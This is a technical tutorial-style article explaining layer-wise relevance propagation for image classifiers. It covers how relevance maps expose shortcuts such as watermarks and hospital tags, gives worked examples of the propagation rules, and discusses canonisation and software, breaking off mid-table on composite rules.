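# Layer-wise relevance propagation and its use for finding shortcuts in vision models

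## What a relevance map shows and what a shortcut is

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, it takes the score the model gives to a class such as "horse" and divides it among the image's pixels. A pixel's share is its relevance, and a heatmap of all the shares is a relevance map. Developers use these maps to check whether a classifier responds to the object it should recognise or to something else that happens to appear in the same pictures, such as a watermark or a mark left by a scanner.

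Bach, Binder and colleagues presented layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They worked mostly in Berlin, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, the Technical University and the Charité hospital, with partners in Seoul and Singapore. Other image classifiers were still in use alongside neural networks, so the paper also covers "bag-of-words" classifiers. These describe small regions of an image, compare the descriptions with a fixed vocabulary of typical regions, and classify the image from the resulting statistics. LRP works on trained models of both kinds and needs no retraining or hand-marking of important pixels.

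### From pixels to a class score

An image enters a neural network as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The network consists of layers, and each layer of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple function, the activation function. In symbols, neuron $j$ outputs

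$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big),$$

where the $a_i$ are the outputs of the layer below, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_j$ is the bias and $\rho$ is the activation function. A common choice for $\rho$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive sum through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a neuron with weights 3 and −4 and no bias. Inputs of 2 and 1 give a sum of 2, and the neuron outputs 2. Raise the second input to 2 and the sum drops to −2, so the neuron outputs 0.

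The last layer holds one number for each class, called the class score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions agree with the labels on a collection of example images.

Each step is easy to follow, but there are far too many for a person to trace. VGG-16, a well-known image network, has 138 million weights and needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one 224-by-224-pixel image, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

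### Contribution and sensitivity

An attribution method is any method that scores input values by their importance for one prediction. LRP is one of many, and they do not all measure the same thing. The difference is easiest to see in a linear model, which is a single weighted sum with no activation function:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b.$$

Here the score is a sum with one term for each input, so input $i$ contributes $w_i \cdot x_i$. Apart from the bias, these contributions add up to the score. LRP extends this property, called conservation, to deep networks, so that the relevances in every layer are meant to add up to the output score.

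Sensitivity analysis, an older kind of attribution, measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. In a linear model, this is the weight $w_i$ (some versions square it or take its absolute value), and it is the same for every image.

Suppose a model computes its score from two pixels with weights 2 and 5, and in a given image their values are 3 and 0. The score is 2·3 + 5·0 = 6. The first pixel contributes all 6 points, and the second contributes none because its value is 0. Sensitivity analysis still ranks the second pixel higher, 5 against 2, because brightening it would raise the score faster. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) phrases the question of what produced the score as "what makes this image a car?" and the question of what would change it as "what makes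 this image more/less a car?".

On real photographs, sensitivity maps and LRP maps can look quite different. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares them on a picture of a scooter. The sensitivity map highlighted stretches of empty street, presumably because a motorbike-like shape there would have raised the score. The LRP map highlighted the scooter-like structures already in the picture.

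Contribution is usually the more useful quantity for finding shortcuts, but it depends on what is in the image. A model may respond strongly to a watermark, yet the watermark will get no relevance in an image that lacks it, just as the second input above got none. A clean-looking map of one image therefore doesn't show that the model is free of shortcuts.

Relevance also has a sign. In a classifier that separates city scenes from everything else, buildings and cars should get positive relevance, and trees negative relevance, because they count against "city". Conservation alone does not guarantee sensible signs, as Bach and colleagues show with a deliberately bad example. If two inputs contribute +8 and −2 to a score of 6, splitting the 6 in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, gives 4.8 and 1.2. The total is still right, but the second input now appears to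 support a prediction it opposed. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, and some of those formulas are better than others.

Deep networks are harder to explain than linear models because their inputs interact. In the function $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$, the effect of each input depends on the other, so there is no obvious way to divide the product between them. The slope of the function at the given image is not much help either. Bach and colleagues point out that it has no direct relationship to the score there, and that it may point towards a nearby peak when the question is what raised the score above zero. LRP works backwards from the class score instead of treating the network as one formula. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, using a formula called a propagation rule.

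Each relevance map explains one class score for one image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises ships, where the wheelhouse matters most in one photograph and the sails or the bow in another. Averaging such maps over many ships leaves little more than a blob in the middle of the frame.

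### Shortcuts, confounders and suppressors

A hypothetical factory wants a classifier to sort photographs of roof tiles into cracked and intact. Staff laid a yellow ruler beside each cracked tile they found to document the damage, but rarely beside intact ones. The ruler is a confounder, a feature of the data that correlates with the label but has nothing to do with what makes a tile cracked.

Suppose training produces a model whose "cracked" score rises whenever a ruler is in the frame. The ruler has become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the task itself. The model will reject a sound tile photographed with a ruler and pass a cracked tile photographed without one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes the correlation in the data from the shortcut in the model. The distinction matters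 because a model can train on confounded data and still rely mainly on the cracks.

The model often does not rely on the crack. Training only compares predictions with labels, so relying on a ruler that predicts the label lowers the error as much as relying on the crack. Steinmann and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to favour whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy, and a bright yellow ruler is easier to learn than a hairline crack.

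Careless collecting is not the only source of confounders. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water than landbirds do, so even a perfectly representative set of bird photographs would tie the background to the label. Whether that makes the background a shortcut depends on what the developer wants. If the task is to recognise the bird from its own features, water is a shortcut; if the task is to sort birds by habitat, water is the evidence. No attribution method can settle this, and someone who knows the task has to. (The word "confounder" also has a stricter meaning in causal statistics, a common cause of two other variables, and Steinmann and colleagues would prefer to keep it for that. Work on relevance maps commonly applies it to the watermark or the ruler itself.)

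A model that relies on a shortcut is also called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to its trainer's involuntary body language. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the name to classifiers that reach the right label from the wrong cue, such as one that recognised horse photographs largely by a source tag in the corner.

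A suppressor carries no information about the label, but it helps a model remove noise from a feature that does. In the tile factory, suppose that cracks and shadows both darken a tile, and that the same shadows fall on a patch of bare wall behind the workbench. The wall carries no information about cracks, but a good model will use it to work out how much of the tile's darkness comes from shadow.

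The arithmetic follows an example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). Let $z$ be +1 for a cracked tile and −1 for an intact one, and let $\eta$ be the depth of the shadow. The tile patch then has the value $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the wall patch has the value $x_2 = \eta$. A tile value of 2 could mean an intact tile in deep shade (−1 + 3) or a cracked one in light shade (1 + 1), so the tile patch alone is unreliable. With weights of 1 and −1, the model computes $x_1 - x_2 = z$ and classifies every tile correctly.

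For a cracked tile in a shadow of 3, the contributions are +4 from the tile and −3 from the wall. The wall's relevance is nearly as large as the tile's but negative, as if the wall were evidence that the tile is sound. A developer who mistook the wall for a shortcut and covered it would make the model worse.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude from cases like this that LRP and many other attribution methods cannot show that a highlighted feature has any statistical link to the label. They write that LRP reduces to the weights in linear models, whereas the definition above gives weight times input. The objection holds either way, because the wall's weight is not zero, and neither is its contribution whenever there is a shadow. The map does describe the computation accurately, since the model subtracts the wall, but that is not enough to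 identify a shortcut. An unexpected region with relevance could be a confounder or a suppressor, and in photographs ordinary things like lighting or weather can be suppressors.

### Why held-out accuracy can miss a shortcut

Developers normally split their images at random, train a classifier on one part, and measure its accuracy on the rest, called validation or test images. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but it may miss one that relies on the ruler, because the held-out photographs come from the same factory and staff and also show the ruler next to the cracked tiles.

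Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It could have passed the first test by using shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so passing did not reveal which one it used.

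The same thing happens with medical images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then make a reasonably good guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, measured how large the gap between validation and test accuracy can get. One task was to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose pictures differ in colour. They chose the images so that 98% of the healthy samples had one hospital's colour and 98% of the cancerous samples had the other's. A model that used only colour would score 98% on validation images drawn the same way, and 50% on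 a test set with all four combinations of diagnosis and hospital in equal numbers. Their trained network scored 99.0% on the validation images and 55.3% on the test set.

They compute accuracy separately for each combination of class and confounder to expose such failures. The average group accuracy is the mean of these accuracies, and the worst group accuracy is the lowest.

| Task | Confounder | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy on test images | Worst group accuracy on test images |
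|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | Hospital colour | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Growing or primordial ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The first three rows come from small sets of 1,000 images in which Delzer and Bender deliberately made the correlation extreme, so they show how badly validation accuracy can mislead but give little evidence of how often it does. The follicle images are closer to ordinary practice because the researchers left the correlation as they found it. Accuracy over all the follicle test images was 84.5%, but the model got fewer than half of the worst group right.

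Checking group accuracies during development would have given some warning. In the tissue task, the worst group accuracy on the validation images was zero, although that group contained only two images. But computing group accuracies requires labelling every image with its confounder, so someone has to know beforehand to look for hospital colour.

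## Computing a relevance map layer by layer

Computing a relevance map requires a trained network, an image and a class to explain, but no labels for confounders. LRP first runs the network forwards on the image and stores every neuron's output, then works backwards from the class score to the pixels.

### The score to start from

Most classifiers end with a softmax, a function that turns the class scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

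$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

LRP normally starts from the pre-softmax score $s_c$, which Samek and colleagues interpret as the total evidence for class $c$. The softmax probability also depends on the scores of all other classes, so the probability of "horse" can rise simply because the score for "cow" fell.

A relevance map that starts from a single class score can highlight features that don't help distinguish that class from another. Suppose a source tag in the corner of a photograph adds 2 points to both the "horse" score and the "cow" score. The tag gets positive relevance in a map of the "horse" score, even though it doesn't affect which of the two scores is higher. A developer who wants to know why the network scored "horse" above "cow" can start from the difference between the two scores instead, so that the tag's contributions cancel.

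At the output layer, the neuron for the chosen class gets a relevance equal to its score, and all the other output neurons get zero. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016) applies this to VGG-16 and a photograph of a castle. The network scored "castle" 11.0, "church" 9.5 and "street sign" 7.1, so the castle map starts from 11.0. In this map, the castle's outline gets positive relevance, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left get negative relevance. If the network has misclassified an image, starting from the score of the correct class can be more useful, because the map then shows what evidence the network found for that class.

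### One step backwards

The contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer is its output times the connecting weight, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. The basic rule of LRP divides the relevance of $j$ in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

If neuron $i$ supplied a third of the sum inside neuron $j$, it receives a third of $R_j$. A neuron usually feeds many others, so its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

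The signs multiply, so an input that lowers a neuron's sum gets relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's. If the neuron has negative relevance, the input gets positive relevance because it reduces evidence against the class.

Conservation follows from swapping the order of the two sums:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

$$= \sum_j R_j\, \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} = \sum_j R_j.$$

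The same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring layers, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the class score.

Conservation is still a weak requirement. A map that gives every pixel an equal share of the score would satisfy it, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*.

The proof also leaves out biases. If neuron $j$ has a bias $b_j$, the denominator becomes $\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j$, and the bias's share of the relevance is not passed on to the inputs. A neuron with contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of 1 passes on three quarters of its relevance. With a bias of −1, the denominator is 2, so the inputs get 2/2 and 1/2 of the relevance, and the neuron passes on one and a half times what it received. In a network with biases, the pixel relevances therefore add up to the score only approximately.

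Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores exact conservation, but the inputs then receive relevance that is due to the bias. In a linear example, Bach and colleagues split the bias equally among all the inputs, which preserves the total but gives some relevance even to inputs that contributed nothing.

### A network with two pixels

A very small network is enough to show the arithmetic. It has two inputs, a pixel on a horse with the value $x_1 = 1$ and a pixel on a source tag with the value $x_2 = 2$. Two hidden neurons feed one output, and there are no biases:

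$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$$

$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1$$

$$f = h_1 + h_2 = 4.$$

The output has a relevance of 4. Neuron $h_1$ supplied 3 of the 4 points and $h_2$ supplied 1, so their relevances are 3 and 1.

The horse contributes 1 to the sum inside $h_1$ and the tag contributes 2, so $h_1$ passes 1 back to the horse and 2 to the tag. In $h_2$, the horse contributes 2 and the tag −1, so $h_2$ passes back 2 and −1. The horse pixel gets 1 + 2 = 3 and the tag pixel gets 2 − 1 = 1. The total is 4, as it should be, and the tag has 25% of it.

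### Why the basic rule gives noisy maps

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives exactly the same map as multiplying each pixel by the gradient, meaning the slope of the score with respect to that pixel. To see this, write each neuron's relevance as its output times some factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. For an active neuron (one with a positive sum), the denominator of the basic rule equals $a_j$ and cancels:

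$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, c_j.$$

The second equation is the chain rule, which software uses to compute gradients. It starts from a factor of 1 at the output, so at the pixels $c_i$ is the gradient and

$$R_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the two-pixel network both hidden neurons are active, so $f = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The gradient is (3, 0.5), and multiplying it by the inputs (1, 2) gives (3, 1) again. Relevance still equals gradient times input when the network has biases, provided the denominators include them, although the total relevance then differs from the score.

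Gradients in deep networks are erratic. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. In a deep network, these jumps are so frequent that two nearly identical images can have very different gradients, a problem researchers call shattered gradients.

For example, suppose the tag's value in the two-pixel network rises from 2 to 3.99. The inputs to $h_2$ then contribute +2 and −1.995, so its output is only 0.005. Its relevance is also 0.005, yet the basic rule passes +2 and −1.995 back to those inputs. The map is (3, 1.995), and the tag's share is 40%. At a value of 4.01, $h_2$ switches off, the map becomes (1, 4.01), and the tag's share is 80%, although the score has only risen from 4.995 to 5.01.

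In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) attribute the basic rule's poor maps in deep networks to noisy gradients. Most of the other rules prevent a nearly inactive neuron from passing on large amounts of positive and negative relevance.

### Rules for the hidden layers

The epsilon rule adds a small number $\epsilon$ to the denominator. With $z_j = \sum_{i'} z_{i'j}$ for the whole sum inside neuron $j$, the form in Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, is

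$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The sign matters because adding a positive $\epsilon$ to a small negative sum could make the denominator zero. The rule prevents division by very small numbers and, with a larger $\epsilon$, reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. When $h_2$ is barely active, an $\epsilon$ of 1 shrinks the magnitudes of the +2 and −1.995 to less than 0.01 each.

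However, the $\epsilon$ absorbs some of the relevance. On the original image, with $\epsilon = 1$ at both layers, the output divides by 5 instead of 4, so $h_1$ receives 2.4 and $h_2$ receives 0.8. Neuron $h_1$ then divides by 4 and passes on 0.6 and 1.2, while $h_2$ divides by 2 and passes on 0.8 and −0.4. The map is (1.4, 0.8), and 1.8 of the 4 points are lost. The effect of a given $\epsilon$ depends on the size of the sums, which can be far larger in one layer than in another. Montavon therefore sets $\epsilon$ to a fraction of the typical size of the sums in each layer.

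The gamma rule keeps the total intact and favours positive contributions. Writing $w_{ij}^+$ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is the basic rule. Setting $\gamma = 1$ doubles every positive weight, so the contributions to $h_2$ become 4 and −1. They add up to 3, and $h_2$ passes on 1.33 and −0.33. The relevance passed on by $h_1$ doesn't change because all its weights are positive. The resulting map is (2.33, 1.67).

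Samek and colleagues justify favouring positive contributions on practical grounds. In a deep network, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt the prediction, and more realistic to assign relevance to a group of pixels.

The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately, with fixed amounts for each:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

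Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution if it is positive, $z_{ij}^-$ is the contribution if it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the supporting inputs receive a total of $2$ times the neuron's relevance and the opposing inputs receive a total of $-1$ times it, even when their contributions nearly cancel.

The basic rule is equivalent to using an $\alpha$ that varies from neuron to neuron, equal to the sum of the positive contributions divided by the sum of all contributions. For $h_2$ on the original image, $\alpha$ is 2/1 = 2. When $h_2$ is barely active, $\alpha$ is 2/0.005 = 400. Fixing $\alpha$ prevents such large values.

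Neuron $h_1$ has no negative contributions, so the second fraction is 0/0. If the software drops that term, $h_1$ passes on twice its relevance and conservation fails. Sign conventions also differ between papers. Anders and colleagues state the constraint as $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and recommend values such as $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. This only works if the formula has a plus sign before $\beta$, but their printed formula has a minus sign.

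The z-plus rule is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and the gamma rule approaches it as $\gamma$ grows:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j.$$

The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions, so neuron $h_2$ passes its whole relevance of 1 to the horse, and the map is (2, 2). The rule is also very stable. As the tag goes from 3.99 to 4.01, the tag's share barely moves from 80%. But a z-plus map has no negative relevance when the starting score is positive, so it cannot show that the tag was reducing $h_2$.

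| Rule | Horse pixel | Tag pixel | Total | Tag's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ at both layers | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 36% |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.33 | 1.67 | 4 | 42% |
| Z-plus | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |

Every row uses the same network and image, so the choice of rule alone raises the tag's share from 25% to 50%. It isn't obvious which row is right, because none of the four rules gives both pixels a relevance equal to the drop in score when that pixel is set to zero. The drop is 1 for the tag, which matches its relevance under the basic rule, and 2 for the horse, which matches its relevance under z-plus.

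### A rule for the pixels

The gamma and z-plus rules suit layers whose inputs are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. But developers usually shift and rescale pixel values before feeding them to the network, which makes dark pixels negative. Also, a pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing to any sum, so the rules so far give it no relevance, even if the neuron responds specifically to darkness.

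The bounded-pixel rule, which papers write as $z^{\mathcal{B}}$, uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $u_i$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - u_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\, R_j,$$

where $w_{ij}^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. In effect, the rule compares each pixel with the value that would have suited the neuron least, which is black for a positive weight and white for a negative one. Take a black pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of −1. Its ordinary contribution is 0, but its term in the numerator is 0 − 0 − 1·(−1) = 1, so it now gets relevance for being dark.

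The bounds must use the same scale as the network's input. In Montavon's code for VGG-16, rescaling turns the red value of a black pixel into about −2.12 and that of a white pixel into about 2.25, so bounds of 0 and 1 would be wrong. The last step adds the relevances of each pixel's red, green and blue values to give one number per pixel.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues designed the first rules largely by intuition. Montavon and colleagues later derived several rules from the Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a function near a chosen point $\tilde{x}$:

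$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

If $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, then $\tilde{x}$ is a root point, and the sum divides the whole score into one term per pixel. A good root point is an image very similar to the original but without the object. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. In their root point, the building is blurred and the trees and sky are unchanged, so the two images differ only in the building.

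Finding such an image for a whole network is slow, and most candidates are poor. Samek and colleagues note that networks behave unpredictably on inputs outside the range of real photographs, so a root point even slightly outside that range can produce a noisy map.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by making a separate expansion for every neuron. An active ReLU neuron is exactly linear, so the expansion has no error, and the only open question is which root point to use. Start from the neuron's current inputs and move them in some direction $v$ until the neuron's sum reaches zero. Each input then changes in proportion to $v_i$, and its term in the expansion is proportional to $v_i w_{ij}$. Since the terms must add up to the neuron's relevance,

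$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

where $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the amount that $j$ passes to $i$. Each direction gives a different rule. The table works this out for $h_2$, whose inputs are (1, 2), whose weights are 2 and −0.5, and whose relevance is 1.

| How the inputs move | Reference point for $h_2$ | Passed to horse and tag | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
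| All shrink to zero together | (0, 0) | 2 and −1 | Basic |
| All shrink together but stop halfway | (0.5, 1) | 1 and −0.5, with 0.5 absorbed | Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ |
| All shrink, those with positive weights twice as fast | (0.33, 1.33) | 1.33 and −0.33 | Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Only those with positive weights shrink | (0.5, 2) | 1 and 0 | Z-plus |
| Along the shortest path to a root | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 and 0.06 | $w^2$ |

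The last rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and suits a first layer whose inputs can take any value. The bounded-pixel rule fits the same scheme, but it moves each pixel towards black or white depending on the sign of its weight.

The table also shows why the basic rule works poorly. The rule compares every image with a completely blank input, which differs from the image much more than it needs to. The z-plus rule makes a smaller change, halving the horse pixel's brightness and leaving the tag unchanged.

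The choice of root point in this derivation remains heuristic, because the mathematics doesn't determine which one is right. The alpha-beta rule with $\beta$ above zero and the flat rule are also heuristic, since neither has a derivation of this kind. The flat rule splits a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs to make a map coarser.

The derivation also treats a neuron's relevance as its output times a constant. This is exact in the hidden layer of the two-pixel network, where the constant is 1. Further down a deep network, the supposed constant depends on the inputs that the expansion varies. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums weaken this dependence, which makes the approximation plausible, but they give no bound on the error.

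Montavon and colleagues tested the approximation on images that pair a digit the network should detect with a distracting one. For comparison, they trained a small extra model to predict the relevance of each neuron, instead of assuming a constant factor. Both methods produced maps of similar quality. The network had only two layers of nonlinearity, so the test is weak evidence of how well the approximation works in networks with dozens.

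The derivation also requires every bias to be zero or negative. A neuron with a positive bias may stay active even when all its inputs are zero, in which case it has no root point. Trained networks do have positive biases, so Montavon and colleagues treat each one as an extra neuron that receives a share of the relevance. This works in practice, but the theory doesn't cover it.

### Pooling, normalisation and skip connections

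Image networks consist mainly of convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Each neuron in such a layer still computes a weighted sum, so the rules above apply unchanged. Other kinds of layer need some preparation before the rules can be applied.

Pooling layers shrink the image by summarising small patches. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so it needs no special rule. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch. Samek and colleagues give all the relevance to that value, while Montavon's tutorial treats the layer as average pooling when passing relevance backward. For a patch with the values 5, 4, 1 and 0, the first method gives all the relevance to the 5. The second, with the basic rule, gives the four values 50%, 40%, 10% and 0% of the relevance.

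Batch normalisation is a layer that keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training. Once training is over, it only shifts and rescales each value by fixed amounts:

$$\text{BN}(x) = w_{BN}\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}} + b_{BN},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a stored mean and variance and $\delta$ is a small constant. This looks harmless, but it can turn a map upside down. Suppose one layer computes $x_1 - x_2$ and the normalisation after it multiplies by −1. With inputs of 1 and 2, the result is 2 − 1 = 1, which $x_2$ raises and $x_1$ lowers. Apply the z-plus rule to the two layers separately, and all the relevance goes to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the positive contribution in the first layer. Merge them into a single layer that computes $x_2 - x_1$, and all the relevance goes to $x_2$.

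So LRP is not implementation-invariant: two networks that compute the same function can get different maps. The usual remedy is canonisation, which means rewriting the network in a standard form before computing the map. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the formulas for merging. For a layer with weights $w_L$ and bias $b_L$ followed by batch normalisation, the merged layer has

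$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}}\, w_L, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}}\,(b_L - \mu) + b_{BN}.$$

This covers VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, three common families of image network. DenseNet is harder, because each block passes its output to all later blocks and normalises its inputs before the ReLU. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalisation and the ReLU, using a ReLU with a shifted threshold, and then merge the normalisation into the next layer. Padding can complicate this merge, because a convolution usually surrounds its input with zeros after the normalisation. The merged bias then has to vary near the border, but a standard convolution uses the same bias everywhere.

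Canonisation generally improved the maps for all the architectures tested, though by how much depended on the measure of quality. However, *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that batch normalisation made the maps unusable in fully connected networks, where every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. This was true whether the normalisation came before or after the activation function, and whether the backward pass skipped it or used the paper's own method for handling it. A fully connected network trained without batch normalisation gave good maps.

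Some older networks use local renormalisation, which divides a neuron's output by a quantity that grows with the outputs of its neighbours. Because this isn't a weighted sum, the layer can't be merged with an adjacent one. The simplest approach is to pass relevance back through the layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues instead used a Taylor expansion, which can give negative relevance to the neighbours that reduced the neuron's output.

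To compare the two, they replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measured how fast the score fell. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the expansion gave clearly better maps with the epsilon rule at $\epsilon = 0.01$ or 1, but slightly worse maps with z-plus.

Skip connections add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, so that information can bypass the layers in between. The basic rule treats this addition as a weighted sum with weights of 1. If the bypass carries 3 and the layers in between produce 1, the rule sends 75% of the relevance along the bypass and 25% through the layers. Software that propagates relevance in place of gradients can easily get this wrong, because the gradient of a sum passes unchanged to both of its terms, so the full amount of relevance would go down each branch. Anders and colleagues solve this for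 ResNet by replacing the plain addition with an explicit layer that has its own rule.

### Cost and software

The basic, epsilon and gamma rules all fit one procedure of four steps for each layer, which both Montavon's tutorial and Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* describe:

1. Compute $z_j = \epsilon + \sum_i a_i\,\rho(w_{ij})$, adding $\rho(b_j)$ if there is a bias.
2. Divide: $s_j = R_j / z_j$.
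3. Send the result back through the weights: $c_i = \sum_j \rho(w_{ij})\, s_j$.
4. Multiply by the outputs: $R_i = a_i c_i$.

The function $\rho$ leaves the weights unchanged for the basic and epsilon rules and adds $\gamma w^+$ to them for the gamma rule. Step 1 is an ordinary forward pass through a copy of the layer with altered weights, and step 3 is a gradient computation. Libraries such as PyTorch already do both for convolutions and average pooling, so there is no need to write out the sums for each type of layer.

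Computing a map therefore takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. Samek and colleagues put the speed at hundreds of maps per second on a graphics processor. A method that covers one patch of the image at a time and reclassifies the result needs a forward pass for every patch. With 32-pixel patches moved 16 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image, that is 13 × 13 = 169 passes.

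Zennit, a PyTorch library, has the widest choice of LRP rules in a comparison by its developers, Anders and colleagues. It can assign different rules to different layers, which is now standard practice, and it merges batch normalisation automatically. They also list two other maintained libraries. By their account, Captum (PyTorch) offers only the epsilon rule, and iNNvestigate (TensorFlow and Keras) has the common rules but is hard to extend. They describe DeepExplain and the early LRP Toolbox as no longer maintained. Julia-XAI provides LRP for Julia. LXT computes LRP as the input times a modified gradient, as its documentation explains in *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*

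Zennit overwrites the gradients of modules, PyTorch's building blocks. According to Zennit's *Getting started*, it therefore works only on models built strictly from modules, including the activation functions. A developer who has written a ReLU as a function call has to replace it with a module first.

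## Choosing propagation rules and checking that the map depends on the model

Early applications of LRP used one propagation rule in every layer. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, show the problems with this using VGG-16 and a photograph of a cat and a dog. The basic rule gave a speckled map because of shattered gradients. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ gave a clean map, but it marked almost the same pixels for "tiger cat" as for "Bernese mountain dog". Neither rule gives a map that is both readable and specific to one class, which a developer needs when looking for a shortcut.

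### A standard combination of rules

The usual solution is a composite, which uses a different rule in each part of the network. For a convolutional network like VGG-16, a typical composite looks like this:

| Part of the network | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | Epsilon, with a small $\epsilon$ | There are few layers above, so gradients are not yet very noisy, and negative relevance helps to separate the classes |
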